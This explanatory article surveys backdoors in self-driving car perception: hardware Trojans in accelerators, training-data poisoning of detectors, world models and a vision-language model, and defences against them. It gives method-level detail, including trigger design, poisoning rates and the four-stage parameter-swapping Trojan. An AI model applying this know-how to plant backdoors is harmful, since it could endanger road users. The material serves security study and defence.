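# Hardware backdoors in the neural network accelerators of self-driving cars

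## How cars use neural network chips, and where a backdoor can enter

Automated cars and driver-assistance systems use neural networks to turn camera images into a description of the road. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on learned numbers called parameters or weights, and a driving network can have many millions of them. Cars run these networks on accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips that do neural network arithmetic fast and with little power.

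A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a system give a wrong output chosen by an attacker under a condition the attacker also chose, and behave normally otherwise. A software-level backdoor is in the training data, the network's parameters or the program that runs the network. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the chip's circuit made during design or manufacture. If the accelerator contains a Trojan, the car can mistake a stop sign for something else even though the carmaker trained a sound network, tested it and loaded it unaltered. Researchers have built such Trojans in laboratories, but nobody has publicly documented one in a car on the road.

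### From camera to brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h. Its front camera records perhaps 30 frames a second, so the car travels a little under half a metre between frames. An image processor corrects the brightness and colour of each frame, and software scales the frame to the network's input size.

The frame then enters the accelerator as a grid of numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by parameters and adds up the products. The last layer produces a box around each object and a score, called a logit, for each possible class, such as stop sign, speed limit sign or pedestrian. The highest logit decides the label. If "stop sign" gets 9.1 and "speed limit" gets 4.0, the car records a stop sign. To change the label, an attacker only has to make a different logit the highest.

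Tracking software links the box to boxes from earlier frames and typically confirms an object only after it appears in several frames. It may also compare the result with data from radar, lidar (a laser scanner) or a stored map. These checks filter out an error in a single frame, but comparing frames does not help when the same error appears in every one.

The planner takes the confirmed objects and the car's position and speed, and chooses a path, in this case one that ends at the stop line. A controller converts the path into a braking request, and the brake unit applies the pressure. In this design the planner receives only the list of objects, not the image, so it treats a wrong label as correct.

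Some cars combine these steps. Horizon Robotics, the Chinese company that makes the Journey chips, says in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that its newest driving software was developed through end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which engineers train the whole system by rewarding good driving. Such a system may have no separate "stop sign" label for an attacker to falsify, and a backdoor in it would show up as a wrong driving path.

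### What an accelerator does, and which ones cars use

A neural network does simple arithmetic, but a great deal of it. A modest first layer might have 64 filters, each covering a patch of three by three pixels in three colours. Each filter needs 27 multiplications at every position, so an image of one million pixels requires about 1.7 billion multiplications for this layer alone, and the network may have a hundred layers. With eight cameras at 30 frames a second, the first layer needs more than 400 billion multiplications a second. An ordinary processor does only a few of these calculations at a time. An accelerator has thousands of small multiply-and-add circuits working side by side, with memory close to them. Manufacturers give its speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations.

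A self-driving car runs its neural network on board because it cannot wait for a data centre to answer over a mobile connection. According to 吴 (2026), in *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account of an interview with Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, training can happen in data centres on large general-purpose chips, but the trained network runs in the vehicle under limits of power, cost, response time and safety.

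NVIDIA's Orin, at 254 TOPS, is the established chip in this market, and NVIDIA describes it as widely used in cars. Its successor, Thor, reaches up to 1,000 TOPS with eight-bit numbers, according to the specification that NVIDIA (2025) published for developers. The complete development computer draws 350 watts. Thor is already in production cars such as the Zeekr 9X, a Chinese SUV with two chips of the Thor-U variant. Global China EV's *Zeekr 9X premium SUV passes 30000 deliveries* reports that more than 30,000 of these cars have been delivered. In Europe, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen's van division and Volvo are all building on one NVIDIA computing platform, but Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, found in October 2026 that none of these projects yet ran as a full commercial service on public roads.

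Tesla designs its own chips. 凤凰网's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4足以实现“超人驾驶”，AI5优先留给Optimus机器人* (2026) reports that its current car computer, AI4, has two chips with three neural network accelerators each. The next chip, AI5, has about ten times AI4's raw computing power, but EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw* (2026) lists humanoid robots and training clusters as its first uses. Faisal's *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (2026) quotes Musk's reply to a customer who asked about new cars: "Cars will remain at AI4." Tesla has also dropped a planned intermediate car chip, AI4.5, according to two people cited in The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*. AI4 is therefore likely to stay in Tesla's cars for some time.

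The chips that ship in the largest numbers are less well known. Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplies the EyeQ series, mostly for driver assistance, and expected to ship 35.0 to 35.5 million of them in 2025, according to StatementDog's *Mobileye Global Inc (MBLY) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. Its shipments rose 11 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, while world car production fell slightly, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Q3 FY2026 Revenue Edges Down 2% YoY to $492 Million* (2026). Horizon Robotics shipped 2.218 million Journey chips in the first half of 2026 and says it has just over half of the driver-assistance market among Chinese domestic brands.

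All of these are ASICs, chips whose circuits are fixed at the factory. Researchers often use an FPGA instead, a chip whose circuit the owner can reconfigure after manufacture, to test an altered accelerator without paying for a production run.

### Quantisation

Training usually stores each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number. Quantisation converts these numbers to short integers, which car chips process faster. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, describe the typical conversion as 32 bits to eight. This cuts the memory needed for parameters to a quarter and slightly reduces accuracy. NVIDIA designed Thor to use as few as four bits, with a form of training that prepares the network for the loss of precision.

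In the simplest scheme, a group of parameters shares one scale factor *s*. The converter replaces each parameter *w* with the integer *q* = round(*w*/*s*), and the chip computes with *s* × *q* instead of *w*. If *s* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.4237, then *q* is 42, the chip uses 0.42, and the error is less than 0.004. Eight bits allow 256 values, here from −1.28 to 1.27. Four bits allow only 16, so covering about the same range takes a scale factor of roughly 0.18. The same parameter then becomes 2 × 0.18 = 0.36, and the error is over 0.06.

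The network in the car therefore differs slightly from the trained network, so tests of the original can miss anything introduced during conversion. Attackers can also exploit this difference. Smith and Ingram cite several studies in which rounding errors from quantisation triggered malicious behaviour.

Quantisation also affects how much harm a changed bit can do. Changing one bit of an eight-bit parameter moves its value by 1 to 128 steps, or 0.01 to 1.28 in the example, and cannot take it outside the range. Changing one bit of a 32-bit floating-point number can turn 0.4 into a number with 38 digits or more. Results on altered memory in one number format therefore need to be retested in the other.

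### Triggers, classes and the two rates

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it. Smith and Ingram reproduce a well-known example from 2017, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign had a yellow square on it. The yellow square is the trigger, "stop sign" is the source class (the kind of object that the network misreads) and "speed limit sign" is the target class (the kind it reports instead). A hardware trigger need not be in the picture. A circuit could count processed frames and act when the count reaches a set number, which would leave no visible evidence of the trigger on the road.

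Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the system classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the system gives the wrong output the attacker chose.

Suppose a car computer whose accelerator has no backdoor classifies 970 of 1,000 ordinary sign images correctly, a clean accuracy of 97.0 per cent. A second computer, with a backdoored accelerator, classifies 969 correctly, or 96.9 per cent, a difference no buyer would find suspicious. Testers then show the second computer 200 images of stop signs with a yellow sticker. It labels 190 of them "speed limit", six "stop" and four "give way". The attack success rate is 190 out of 200, or 95 per cent. The four "give way" answers are not included in the 190, but they are also errors and could matter just as much at a junction.

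Both rates usually refer to single images, while a car receives dozens of images of the same sign as it approaches. If an attack succeeds on 95 per cent of images, the chance that the car drives through the junction could be higher or lower than 95 per cent, depending on how the tracking works and on what the map or the other sensors contribute.

### Adversarial examples and random faults

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input altered to fool an unmodified model. In the best-known case, which Smith and Ingram also show, a pattern too faint for people to see makes a network classify a school bus as an ostrich. The attacker calculates the pattern to exploit a weakness left by training. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must first reach the model or the chip, but the trigger can then be as crude as a coloured sticker. Smith and Ingram argue that tampering with the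 system around a model is often more practical than calculating adversarial inputs, provided the attacker already has access. For a car chip, most of the difficulty lies in getting that access.

Radiation, heat and ageing cause random hardware faults, which change a stored bit or upset a calculation. Most of these faults make no difference to the final label. Engineers can estimate how often they occur and design for that rate, but the estimate is of little use against an attacker who chooses when a fault happens. The car industry therefore has separate standards for the two problems. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21434 covers cybersecurity. NVIDIA's *Take It for a Spin* cites both for Thor.

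Stored bits can change by chance, but in a Rowhammer attack someone changes them deliberately by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. An investigator with only one misread road sign as evidence could not tell which of these causes was responsible.

### The hands a chip passes through

Few companies make a car computer from start to finish. An attacker's reach depends on the stage at which they get access.

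| Stage | Who has access | What an attacker there could alter |
|---|---|---|
| IP core | The supplier of a ready-made circuit design | One block, in every chip that includes it |
| Chip design | The chip company and its contractors | Any block, or the connections between blocks |
| Design tools | Makers of the software that turns a design into a physical layout | The layout, while the engineers' own files stay clean |
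| Factory | The manufacturer, and firms that package and test chips | The physical circuit, in all copies or in some batches |
| Assembly | Suppliers that mount the chip on a board with memory and start-up software | The board, the memory contents or the start-up software |
| Workshop | Mechanics and anyone else with physical access | The computer of one car |
| Update | Whoever controls the update servers and signing keys | Software and parameters in many cars at once, but not a fixed circuit |

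IP cores matter because a large chip combines blocks from many sources, and each buyer relies on assumptions about the others. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined the control interface of an accelerator design that NVIDIA publishes for anyone to use. In simulation, they sent it 31 requests without proof of authority. The block accepted all of them and passed 30 on to its internal units; the other went to an address with nothing behind it. The missing check is an omission, not a Trojan. They limit the finding to the block on its own, since the company that builds it into a larger chip can add a check in front of it. That company has to know the check is needed, however. Hasan and colleagues also warn that weaknesses introduced before fabrication can stay undetected until the chip is in use.

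Even a chip that a carmaker designs for itself, such as Tesla's AI5, can pass through several companies. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC*, relays a Taiwanese report that Global Unichip, an affiliate of the manufacturer TSMC, has won design and manufacturing work on AI5, and Faisal expects both TSMC and Samsung to produce it. Suppliers such as Continental provide finished car computers that use Thor, and NVIDIA's *Driving Impact* reports that Magna will develop complete driving systems around the chip. Horizon Robotics now earns more from licences and services than from selling products, so a carmaker may depend on Horizon's technology without buying a Horizon chip. None of this is evidence of tampering, but it means that a carmaker that trusts its accelerator is largely trusting companies it may have no contract with.

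A model has its own supply chain. Outside firms may collect and label the images. Developers often start from a network someone else has trained and use free software libraries to train it further. Another tool quantises the trained network and converts it to the chip's format, and updates replace it after the car is sold. Smith and Ingram report security problems at several of these points. In late 2022, for example, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular training library. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the public repository Hugging Face. Those models carried ordinary malware, not backdoors that make a network misread signs, but they reached developers by the same route a backdoored network would take.

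A chip's circuits stay the same for the life of the car, while the model running on them changes with every major update. Musk told shareholders that the driving software on Tesla's AI4 chip had become about ten times more efficient since early 2025, according to 新浪网's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026). Model updates are an obstacle for hardware attackers, because a Trojan fitted to one network's parameters may stop working when that network is replaced. However, installing a clean model does not remove the Trojan from the chip.

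### Why a car is a special case

If the accelerator in a phone mislabels a photograph, the owner can look again. No person can approve each label before a self-driving car acts on it, because at 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 metres in a second, and the steps from image to brakes have to finish in a fraction of that time.

The remaining safeguard is a person who can step in after the car makes a mistake. With driver assistance, the driver is still responsible and may notice that the car is not slowing down. Some robotaxi services keep a trained employee at the wheel for the same purpose, as Mobileye's public service in Hamburg did in autumn 2026, according to Gasgoo. A driverless service has no such person on board, and staff in a remote control room would probably learn of a missed stop sign too late to intervene.

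The other difference is scale. Horizon Robotics says that more than 25 carmakers have chosen its Journey 6B chip, and it expects lifetime sales above 20 million. A Trojan in the design of such a chip would be in every copy, across many brands of car. A second computer of the same design in the same car would contain it too. Each copy would still need its trigger. A sticker would affect only the cars that pass it, but a frame counter could activate the Trojan in many places without anyone going near the cars. A shared design does give defenders one advantage, because an inspector who finds the Trojan in one chip knows that all the others have it. Because the circuit is fixed, carmakers would then have to work around the fault in software, if they could, or replace the chips in millions of vehicles.

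## Backdoors placed in the driving model itself

An attacker can make a car misread a stop sign by altering the driving model's training data, without touching the chip. The model learns from examples that people collect and label, so anyone who can add altered examples to that collection can teach it a false rule along with the true ones. Researchers have built software-level backdoors of this kind since at least 2017. Because these backdoors require no access to the chip's design or manufacture, a hardware Trojan is only worth an attacker's effort if it can do something they cannot.

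### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads one that someone else has trained. The customer chooses the network's structure and tests the trained network on images the trainer has never seen, but the trainer controls everything else.

Gu and colleagues then acted as the dishonest trainer to make the yellow-square backdoor described earlier. They pasted an image about the size of a Post-it note onto the signs in copies of stop-sign pictures, labelled these copies "speed limit" and added them to the ordinary training pictures. Stop signs without the image kept their correct label. The network learned to recognise those signs as usual, but to classify stop signs with the image as speed-limit signs.

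The network was a detector, which locates and names the objects in a picture. The dataset contained 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The table gives the results in per cent for a network without a backdoor and for three backdoored networks, each triggered by a different sticker.

| Sticker | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
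|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The averages would pass many acceptance tests. But accuracy on speed limit signs fell further, by 12 points with the bomb, so a customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

These stickers existed only in the image files. For a physical test, Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. One photograph shows that a real sticker can work, but is not enough to estimate how often it would. In 2024, Doan and colleagues found that backdoors trained with digital stickers carry over poorly to real traffic signs and proposed a way to narrow the gap, according to *BadDet+* (2026), a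 study of backdoors in detectors.

A backdoor can survive when a network is retrained for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored American network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which fall into five different classes. They kept the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and trained the final layers from scratch. The adapted network classified 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent for a network adapted from one without a backdoor. When the signs had the sticker on them, accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent for the backdoored network and 70.2 per cent for the other.

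The rule that turned stop signs into speed limits could not carry over, because the new network had neither class. The network was still sensitive to the sticker, which made errors of all kinds more likely. Gu and colleagues also tested a version with a backdoor they had strengthened before release, and its accuracy fell to 45.1 per cent with the sticker. The 25 per cent drop in the paper's abstract refers to this version. The strengthened version was also easier to detect, because it classified only 68.3 per cent of clean signs correctly.

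### ShrinkBox

An inspector can find pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit" in the training data for BadNets. Most later attacks on detectors leave similar evidence, because they make an object appear, disappear or change class. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) left every object in place with its correct label and changed only the size of the box around it.

Their target was a collision warning system for cheap cars, which has a camera but no radar or lidar. A detector draws a box around each vehicle ahead, and a second, much smaller network called DECADE estimates the distance mainly from the size of the box. This works because a car looks smaller the farther away it is. Shahzad and colleagues describe the relationship as

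*d* = *k*/*h* + *c*,

where *d* is the distance in metres, *h* is the height of the box in pixels, and *k* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. Suppose *k* is 1,080 and *c* is 0, which is about right for a car 1.5 m tall and a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels. A car 20 m ahead then gets a box 54 pixels tall. If the detector draws the box 43.2 pixels tall instead, the estimate becomes 1,080/43.2, or 25 m. Eleven missing pixels have moved the car five metres away.

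Suppose a driver approaches a stationary car at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the system sounds a warning when a collision is two seconds away, at 30 m. The driver takes a second to react, covering 15 m, and then brakes hard, stopping after another 14 m, about a metre short of the stationary car. If the system overestimates every distance by 5 m, the warning comes when the true gap is 25 m. It is only a third of a second late, but the driver hits the stationary car at about 29 km/h.

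Shahzad and colleagues aimed for an error of five metres. In their study, the attacker controls part of the training data, including both the images and the bounding boxes. The trigger is a picture of a Poké Ball pasted on the middle of the vehicle ahead, 40 per cent as tall as the vehicle's bounding box. On a real car, it would be a disc about 60 cm across. A driver behind would probably notice it but would have no reason to think it dangerous.

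They trained 60 detectors from the YOLO family, popular for its speed, on KITTI, a public collection of street images recorded from a car. Six were clean, and 54 were backdoored with different shares of poisoned examples. In one mid-sized detector, altering 4 per cent of the suitable cars in the training set, or about 590 cars, was enough for the attack to succeed 96 per cent of the time. Larger networks learned the false rule more readily. With 1 per cent of the cars altered, the attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time on the smallest version of YOLOv10 and 87 per cent of the time on the medium version.

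On cars with the trigger, the average error in distance rose from 1.67 m to as much as 5.51 m. The largest error appeared when half of the suitable cars had been altered, and the 96 per cent figure comes from a different detector. Still, detectors with success rates above 95 per cent generally produced errors of about 5 m.

The success rate may be somewhat too high. An attack counts as successful if the height of the predicted box is closer to the false height than to the true one, but the calculation includes only predicted boxes that overlap the false box by at least 60 per cent (the area they share, divided by the area they cover together). With the constants in the example above, a correct box around a car less than about 17 m away would not overlap that much, so if the backdoor failed on such a car, the failure would not be counted.

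These tests used only still images. Shahzad and colleagues measured distances but not warnings, and did not test a simulated or real car. A car with lidar would have a second measurement to compare with the false one, but lidar networks can have backdoors too. In *MOBA* (2025), the trigger is a material attached to the attacker's own vehicle, and nearby cars with a backdoored lidar network then fail to detect that vehicle accurately. The evaluation used real data collected outdoors, which is a more realistic test of a trigger than pasting a picture into a file.

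### BadDreamer

Some newer driving systems contain a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will develop over the next few frames of video. The planner chooses a path based on that prediction. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks the prediction in an open-source system made up of a video model, VaViM, and a path-planning network, VaVAM.

Their attacker can add a small share of altered clips to the data a developer uses to fine-tune the video model, that is, to train an existing model a little further. The attacker cannot change the planner, the paths it learns from or the software in the car. Each altered clip has eight frames. The attacker adds an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the first four, which the model receives as input. The last four, which it has to predict, are from the original recording and show no rider, so the model learns that such riders vanish.

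When 5 per cent of the clips were altered, the rider disappeared from all four predicted frames in 92.5 per cent of tests. The planner drove on when it should have slowed, yielded or stopped in 90.3 per cent, and both failures occurred together in 86.2 per cent. The same system fine-tuned on clean clips had rates of 18.8, 17.5 and 12.5 per cent, so the backdoor made the combined failure about seven times as common. On ordinary clips, the backdoored system scored slightly better than the clean one for both picture quality and planned paths, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have preferred it.

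Shuai and colleagues also tested objects that resembled the trigger. A rider in blue produced the combined failure in 24.6 per cent of tests and a yellow bicycle in 31.4 per cent. They reasonably present this as evidence that the backdoor responds to its intended trigger, but both rates are well above the clean system's 12.5 per cent for the yellow rider. The backdoor also seems to endanger other cyclists, and a tester who tried enough different cyclists might notice something wrong without guessing the trigger.

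The tests used recorded front-camera clips from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, with the riders edited in. The planner's choices had no effect on the next frame, so the tests did not simulate a drive or measure collisions. The number of test clips is uncertain. An appendix lists 28 for the system with 5 per cent altered data, but no whole number out of 28 gives 92.5 per cent. Shuai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one system and one trigger, and they make no claim about cars with several kinds of sensor.

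### Graffiti and a question in another language

A vision-language model takes images and a written question and answers in words. In a car, it might be asked which object matters most or what to do next. In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave such a model a backdoor. The trigger combines graffiti on a wall in the camera's view with a question in Chinese or another language besides English, the language of most driving data.

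An attacker would need to alter part of the fine-tuning data, get the graffiti into view and make sure the question is in the right language. The last condition could be the hardest to meet. If the car's software writes the questions, they will presumably always be in the same language, and an attacker who can only paint graffiti could not change it.

When 10 per cent of the training examples were altered, both sizes of the model gave the attacker's chosen output on every triggered test question. The 90 per cent success rate in the abstract is the larger model's average across three different proportions of altered data. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of five per cent, which is consistent with a test of only 20 triggered questions, so small differences between the rates mean little.

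Wang and colleagues also tested each half of the trigger separately. Averaged over the three shares, the foreign-language question alone succeeded 85 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 95 per cent on the larger. Graffiti alone succeeded 30 per cent of the time on the smaller model and 12 per cent on the larger. The two together succeeded 90 per cent of the time on the larger model, slightly less often than the question alone. The danger from paint on a wall is therefore much smaller than a reader would infer from the headline figure. The researchers tested the models with questions about nuScenes images and did not use the answers to steer a vehicle, either in simulation or on a road.

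### What defenders can do with a model

Accuracy tests rarely reveal a backdoor, so a carmaker that receives a trained network needs other defences. These fall into four main types, which require very different kinds of access.

| Defence | Access to the model | Other needs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a trigger | Running it at will, and usually reading its parameters | Some clean images |
| Inspecting activations | The values inside the network as it runs | Often the training data |
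| Pruning and fine-tuning | Reading and changing its parameters | Clean, labelled images and computing time |
| Checking the signature | The file only | The signer's public key |

The best-known search method is Neural Cleanse. As *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains, it looks for the smallest change to an input that consistently produces a particular wrong answer. Making a network mistake every stop sign for a speed limit sign should normally require a large change to the picture. If a patch the size of a Post-it note is enough, it is probably the trigger or something close to it. However, some attackers have designed backdoors to evade this method.

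Searching for a trigger is harder in an object detector than in a network that gives one label per picture. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the search becomes unmanageable if the defender does not know the trigger's size, shape or style. Their method, DistScan, does not need the trigger or the model's parameters. A detector first proposes many boxes and then discards the duplicates. DistScan counts how often each class appears among the first proposals and compares this with its frequency in the training data, because a backdoor tends to disturb the proportions even on clean images. It correctly classified 97 per cent of 288 detectors as clean or backdoored, although the cut-off was chosen to work best on those same detectors. The attacks in that test affected whole scenes. DistScan ignores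 the size of boxes, so it would probably miss ShrinkBox, which changes no classes.

The second family of methods examines the network's activations, or internal values. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) recreated the stop-sign backdoor and recorded the activations in the last hidden layer for every training picture labelled "speed limit". The activations fell into two groups, one from real speed limit signs and the other from stop signs with a sticker, which the network classified as speed limit signs for a different reason. A person could then look at the smaller group and see what was wrong. This method requires the training data, which a supplier may refuse to hand over. It also works less well with subtle triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021)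 gives the example of a single altered pixel, where the two groups cannot be separated well.

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. Backdoors often occupy neurons that stay inactive on clean images, so *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) deletes such neurons (pruning) and then trains the remaining network on clean images (fine-tuning). On a road sign network with a backdoor meant to cause any wrong label, fine-tuning alone reduced the attack success rate only from 99 to 92 per cent, because training on clean images barely changes neurons that those images never activate. This also helps to explain why a backdoor can outlast retraining. Pruning and fine-tuning together reduced the rate to 29 per cent, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Liu and colleagues then built a backdoor that shared its neurons with normal sign recognition, so that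 pruning could not single it out. The combined defence reduced that attack's success rate from 90 to 37 per cent. Both remaining rates are far too high for a stop sign, and a carmaker would have to repeat its safety tests on the altered network.

There is also some reason to doubt the published success rates for defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defences and found that 73 per cent had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small, simple images, and that only 58 per cent considered an attacker who knew about the defence. They then tested 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs, only Metasift stopped the backdoors while keeping the network useful. The others left the backdoor working or ruined the network's accuracy. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge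 may have disadvantaged some, and they tested image classifiers, not driving systems. The result is still discouraging for a carmaker that buys a finished network, because Metasift screens the data before training begins.

Checking a signature is much simpler. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, and signs it with a secret key. The car recomputes the hash and checks the signature before it loads the model. The check fails if anyone has changed even one parameter. Gu and colleagues recommended signatures after looking at the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular public source of trained networks. They found 22 entries with no hash. One well-known model did not match its published hash, probably by mistake, and nobody had mentioned the mismatch in the 24 comments on its page.

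A signature protects the model file only against changes made after signing. If the backdoor came from the training data, the developer signs it along with everything else, and the check succeeds in every car. A signature also cannot show how the file will behave on a given computer. Some altered models misbehave only on certain chips, and an attack on the accelerator itself does not change the model file, so the signature remains valid.

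## A traffic-sign backdoor inside a commercial accelerator

A valid signature proves that the right parameters are in the car's memory, but not that the accelerator uses them. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues exploited this gap by putting a Trojan into a commercial accelerator, the Vitis AI DPU from Xilinx. The Trojan replaces 30 parameters of a traffic-sign network as they enter the chip. The network then usually classifies a stop sign as a right-of-way sign if the stop sign carries a certain pattern. When the team presented the attack at a security conference in December 2024, researchers had been proposing hardware Trojans for neural networks for six years, but the early designs relied on conditions that an attacker targeting a car chip would rarely find.

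### The first proposals

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, considered a chip built for a single network, which is finished before the factory receives the design. An attacker at the factory can read the whole network from the design files, but not the training images. The attacker picks one image, runs it through the network and calculates which neurons' outputs would have to change for the label to change. The Trojan alters those outputs when the chosen image appears and otherwise does nothing.

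Clements and Lao tried this on two seven-layer networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs. The attack changed the label of the chosen image in 95 to 100 per cent of trials and left every prediction on the ordinary test images unchanged. The abstract gives the size of the change as 0.03 per cent of the neurons in the digit network's fifth layer, or about two out of 5,880, but in the detailed results this figure is for attacks that accept any wrong label. To get a particular wrong label for an ordinary-looking image, the attacker had to alter 0.39 per cent, or about 23 neurons. They ran these tests in software and only sketched the circuits, so they inferred from the number of neurons that the Trojan would be hard to find.

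A Trojan triggered only by one exact image is of little use on a road, because the camera never records the same picture twice. Recognising the same sticker in many different pictures is harder, as Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) point out in *HAMLOCK*, which describes a later attack that alters both the chip and the model.

*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018), published at almost the same time, describes a more powerful attacker. In its scenario, one company supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares a network to run on it. That software retrains the network so that one part of it, used alone, gives the attacker's answers, while the complete network works normally. A signal inside the chip switches from the complete network to the hidden part, so the pictures need no sticker.

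In a test with small photographs, the switch made the network confuse aeroplanes and cars 92.6 per cent of the time. In normal use its accuracy was 91.78 per cent, against 91.79 per cent for the original network. On a chip that arranges its arithmetic differently, the attack succeeded only 70.4 per cent of the time. The simplest switch is a wire to one of the chip's pins, but Amgain and colleagues object that the attacker would have to reach the chip while it is running. The hidden part also consists of ordinary parameters, so a customer could in principle find it by examining the converted network.

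In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues called such scenarios impractical because they require access to the network, the software and the chip design all at once. Their Trojan sits in the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the accelerator and the main memory, and requires no information about the network. It uses the pattern of reads and writes to detect when a new image arrives, then checks whether the image is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. If so, it sets part of the network's intermediate results to zero.

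A fractal remains recognisable when software crops or shrinks it, and the Trojan detected it in every test with blur, scaling, cropping or slight rotation. The circuit took up 0.088 per cent of the memory controller's area. Erasing data throughout the layers that analyse the image reduced accuracy by more than 90 per cent, but the attacker could not choose which wrong label the network gave.

The simpler version also reacted to about two in 10,000 ordinary photographs. At 30 frames a second, it would raise a false alarm about every three minutes, and the car's owner would soon notice. A version with a second check had no false alarms in almost 1.3 million photographs, about as many frames as one camera records in 12 hours.

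An attacker in 2019 therefore had to know the network in advance to choose which wrong label it would output, and could otherwise do little more than cause random errors.

### A Trojan that waits for its network

Chip companies design accelerators to run any network, and the network a particular car will use often does not exist when the chip goes to the factory. Its developers may also work for a different company. An attacker at the factory therefore cannot know which parameters to change. Warnecke and colleagues solved this problem by building the Trojan empty and filling it later. In *Machine Learning Backdoors in Hardware* (2024), an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute involved in the work, co-author Konrad Rieck says the two main difficulties were this problem and making the backdoor small enough to fit into the chip.

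The attack has four stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan insertion | Adds a circuit that can swap parameters but has nothing to swap yet | The chip's design files or circuit description, before or during manufacture |
| Backdoor compression | Copies the trained network and finds a backdoor that changes very few parameters | The finished network, for example from a car already on the road, but not the training data |
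| Backdoor loading | Writes the changed parameters into the Trojan | The car's computer, through an update, a workshop visit or a break-in |
| Backdoor execution | Puts the trigger on a stop sign | Only the sign |

The swap is possible because an accelerator has too little memory to hold a whole network. For every image, it fetches the parameters from main memory in pieces, without any information about the network they belong to. The Trojan checks each piece against its list and replaces any listed parameter with the attacker's value before the arithmetic begins. If the computer is running another network, nothing matches and the Trojan does nothing.

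Different people could carry out the stages. Anyone who helps design or manufacture the chip could insert the Trojan, as could someone who intercepts the files between companies. Warnecke and colleagues argue that one dishonest party is often enough to insert it. Xilinx publishes its accelerator's circuit description only in encrypted form, but they note that other researchers had already found weaknesses in this kind of encryption, so that party would not have to be Xilinx. Someone else could prepare and load the backdoor years later without knowing how the circuit works.

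The attacker could also put the Trojan in every car with a certain chip and load the parameters into only a few of them. The other cars would respond normally to a stop sign with the trigger, and an investigator who tested one would find nothing wrong.

### Finding a backdoor with few changes

Every changed parameter takes up space in the Trojan, so the attacker wants as few changes as possible. Let *θ* stand for the network's original parameters and *δ* for a list of changes, one for each parameter and most of them zero. Let *f*(*x*; *θ* + *δ*) be the label that the changed network gives to image *x*. The task is to

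minimise ‖*δ*‖₀

subject to *f*(*x*; *θ* + *δ*) = "stop" and *f*(*x* + *T*; *θ* + *δ*) = "right of way" for every *x* in *F*.

*F* is a set of stop sign pictures, *T* is the trigger, and ‖*δ*‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in *δ*. The attacker looks for the fewest parameter changes that make the network read every stop sign with the trigger as a right-of-way sign while still recognising ordinary stop signs. Warnecke and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not have the training pictures, so they photographed 30 stop signs in their own city.

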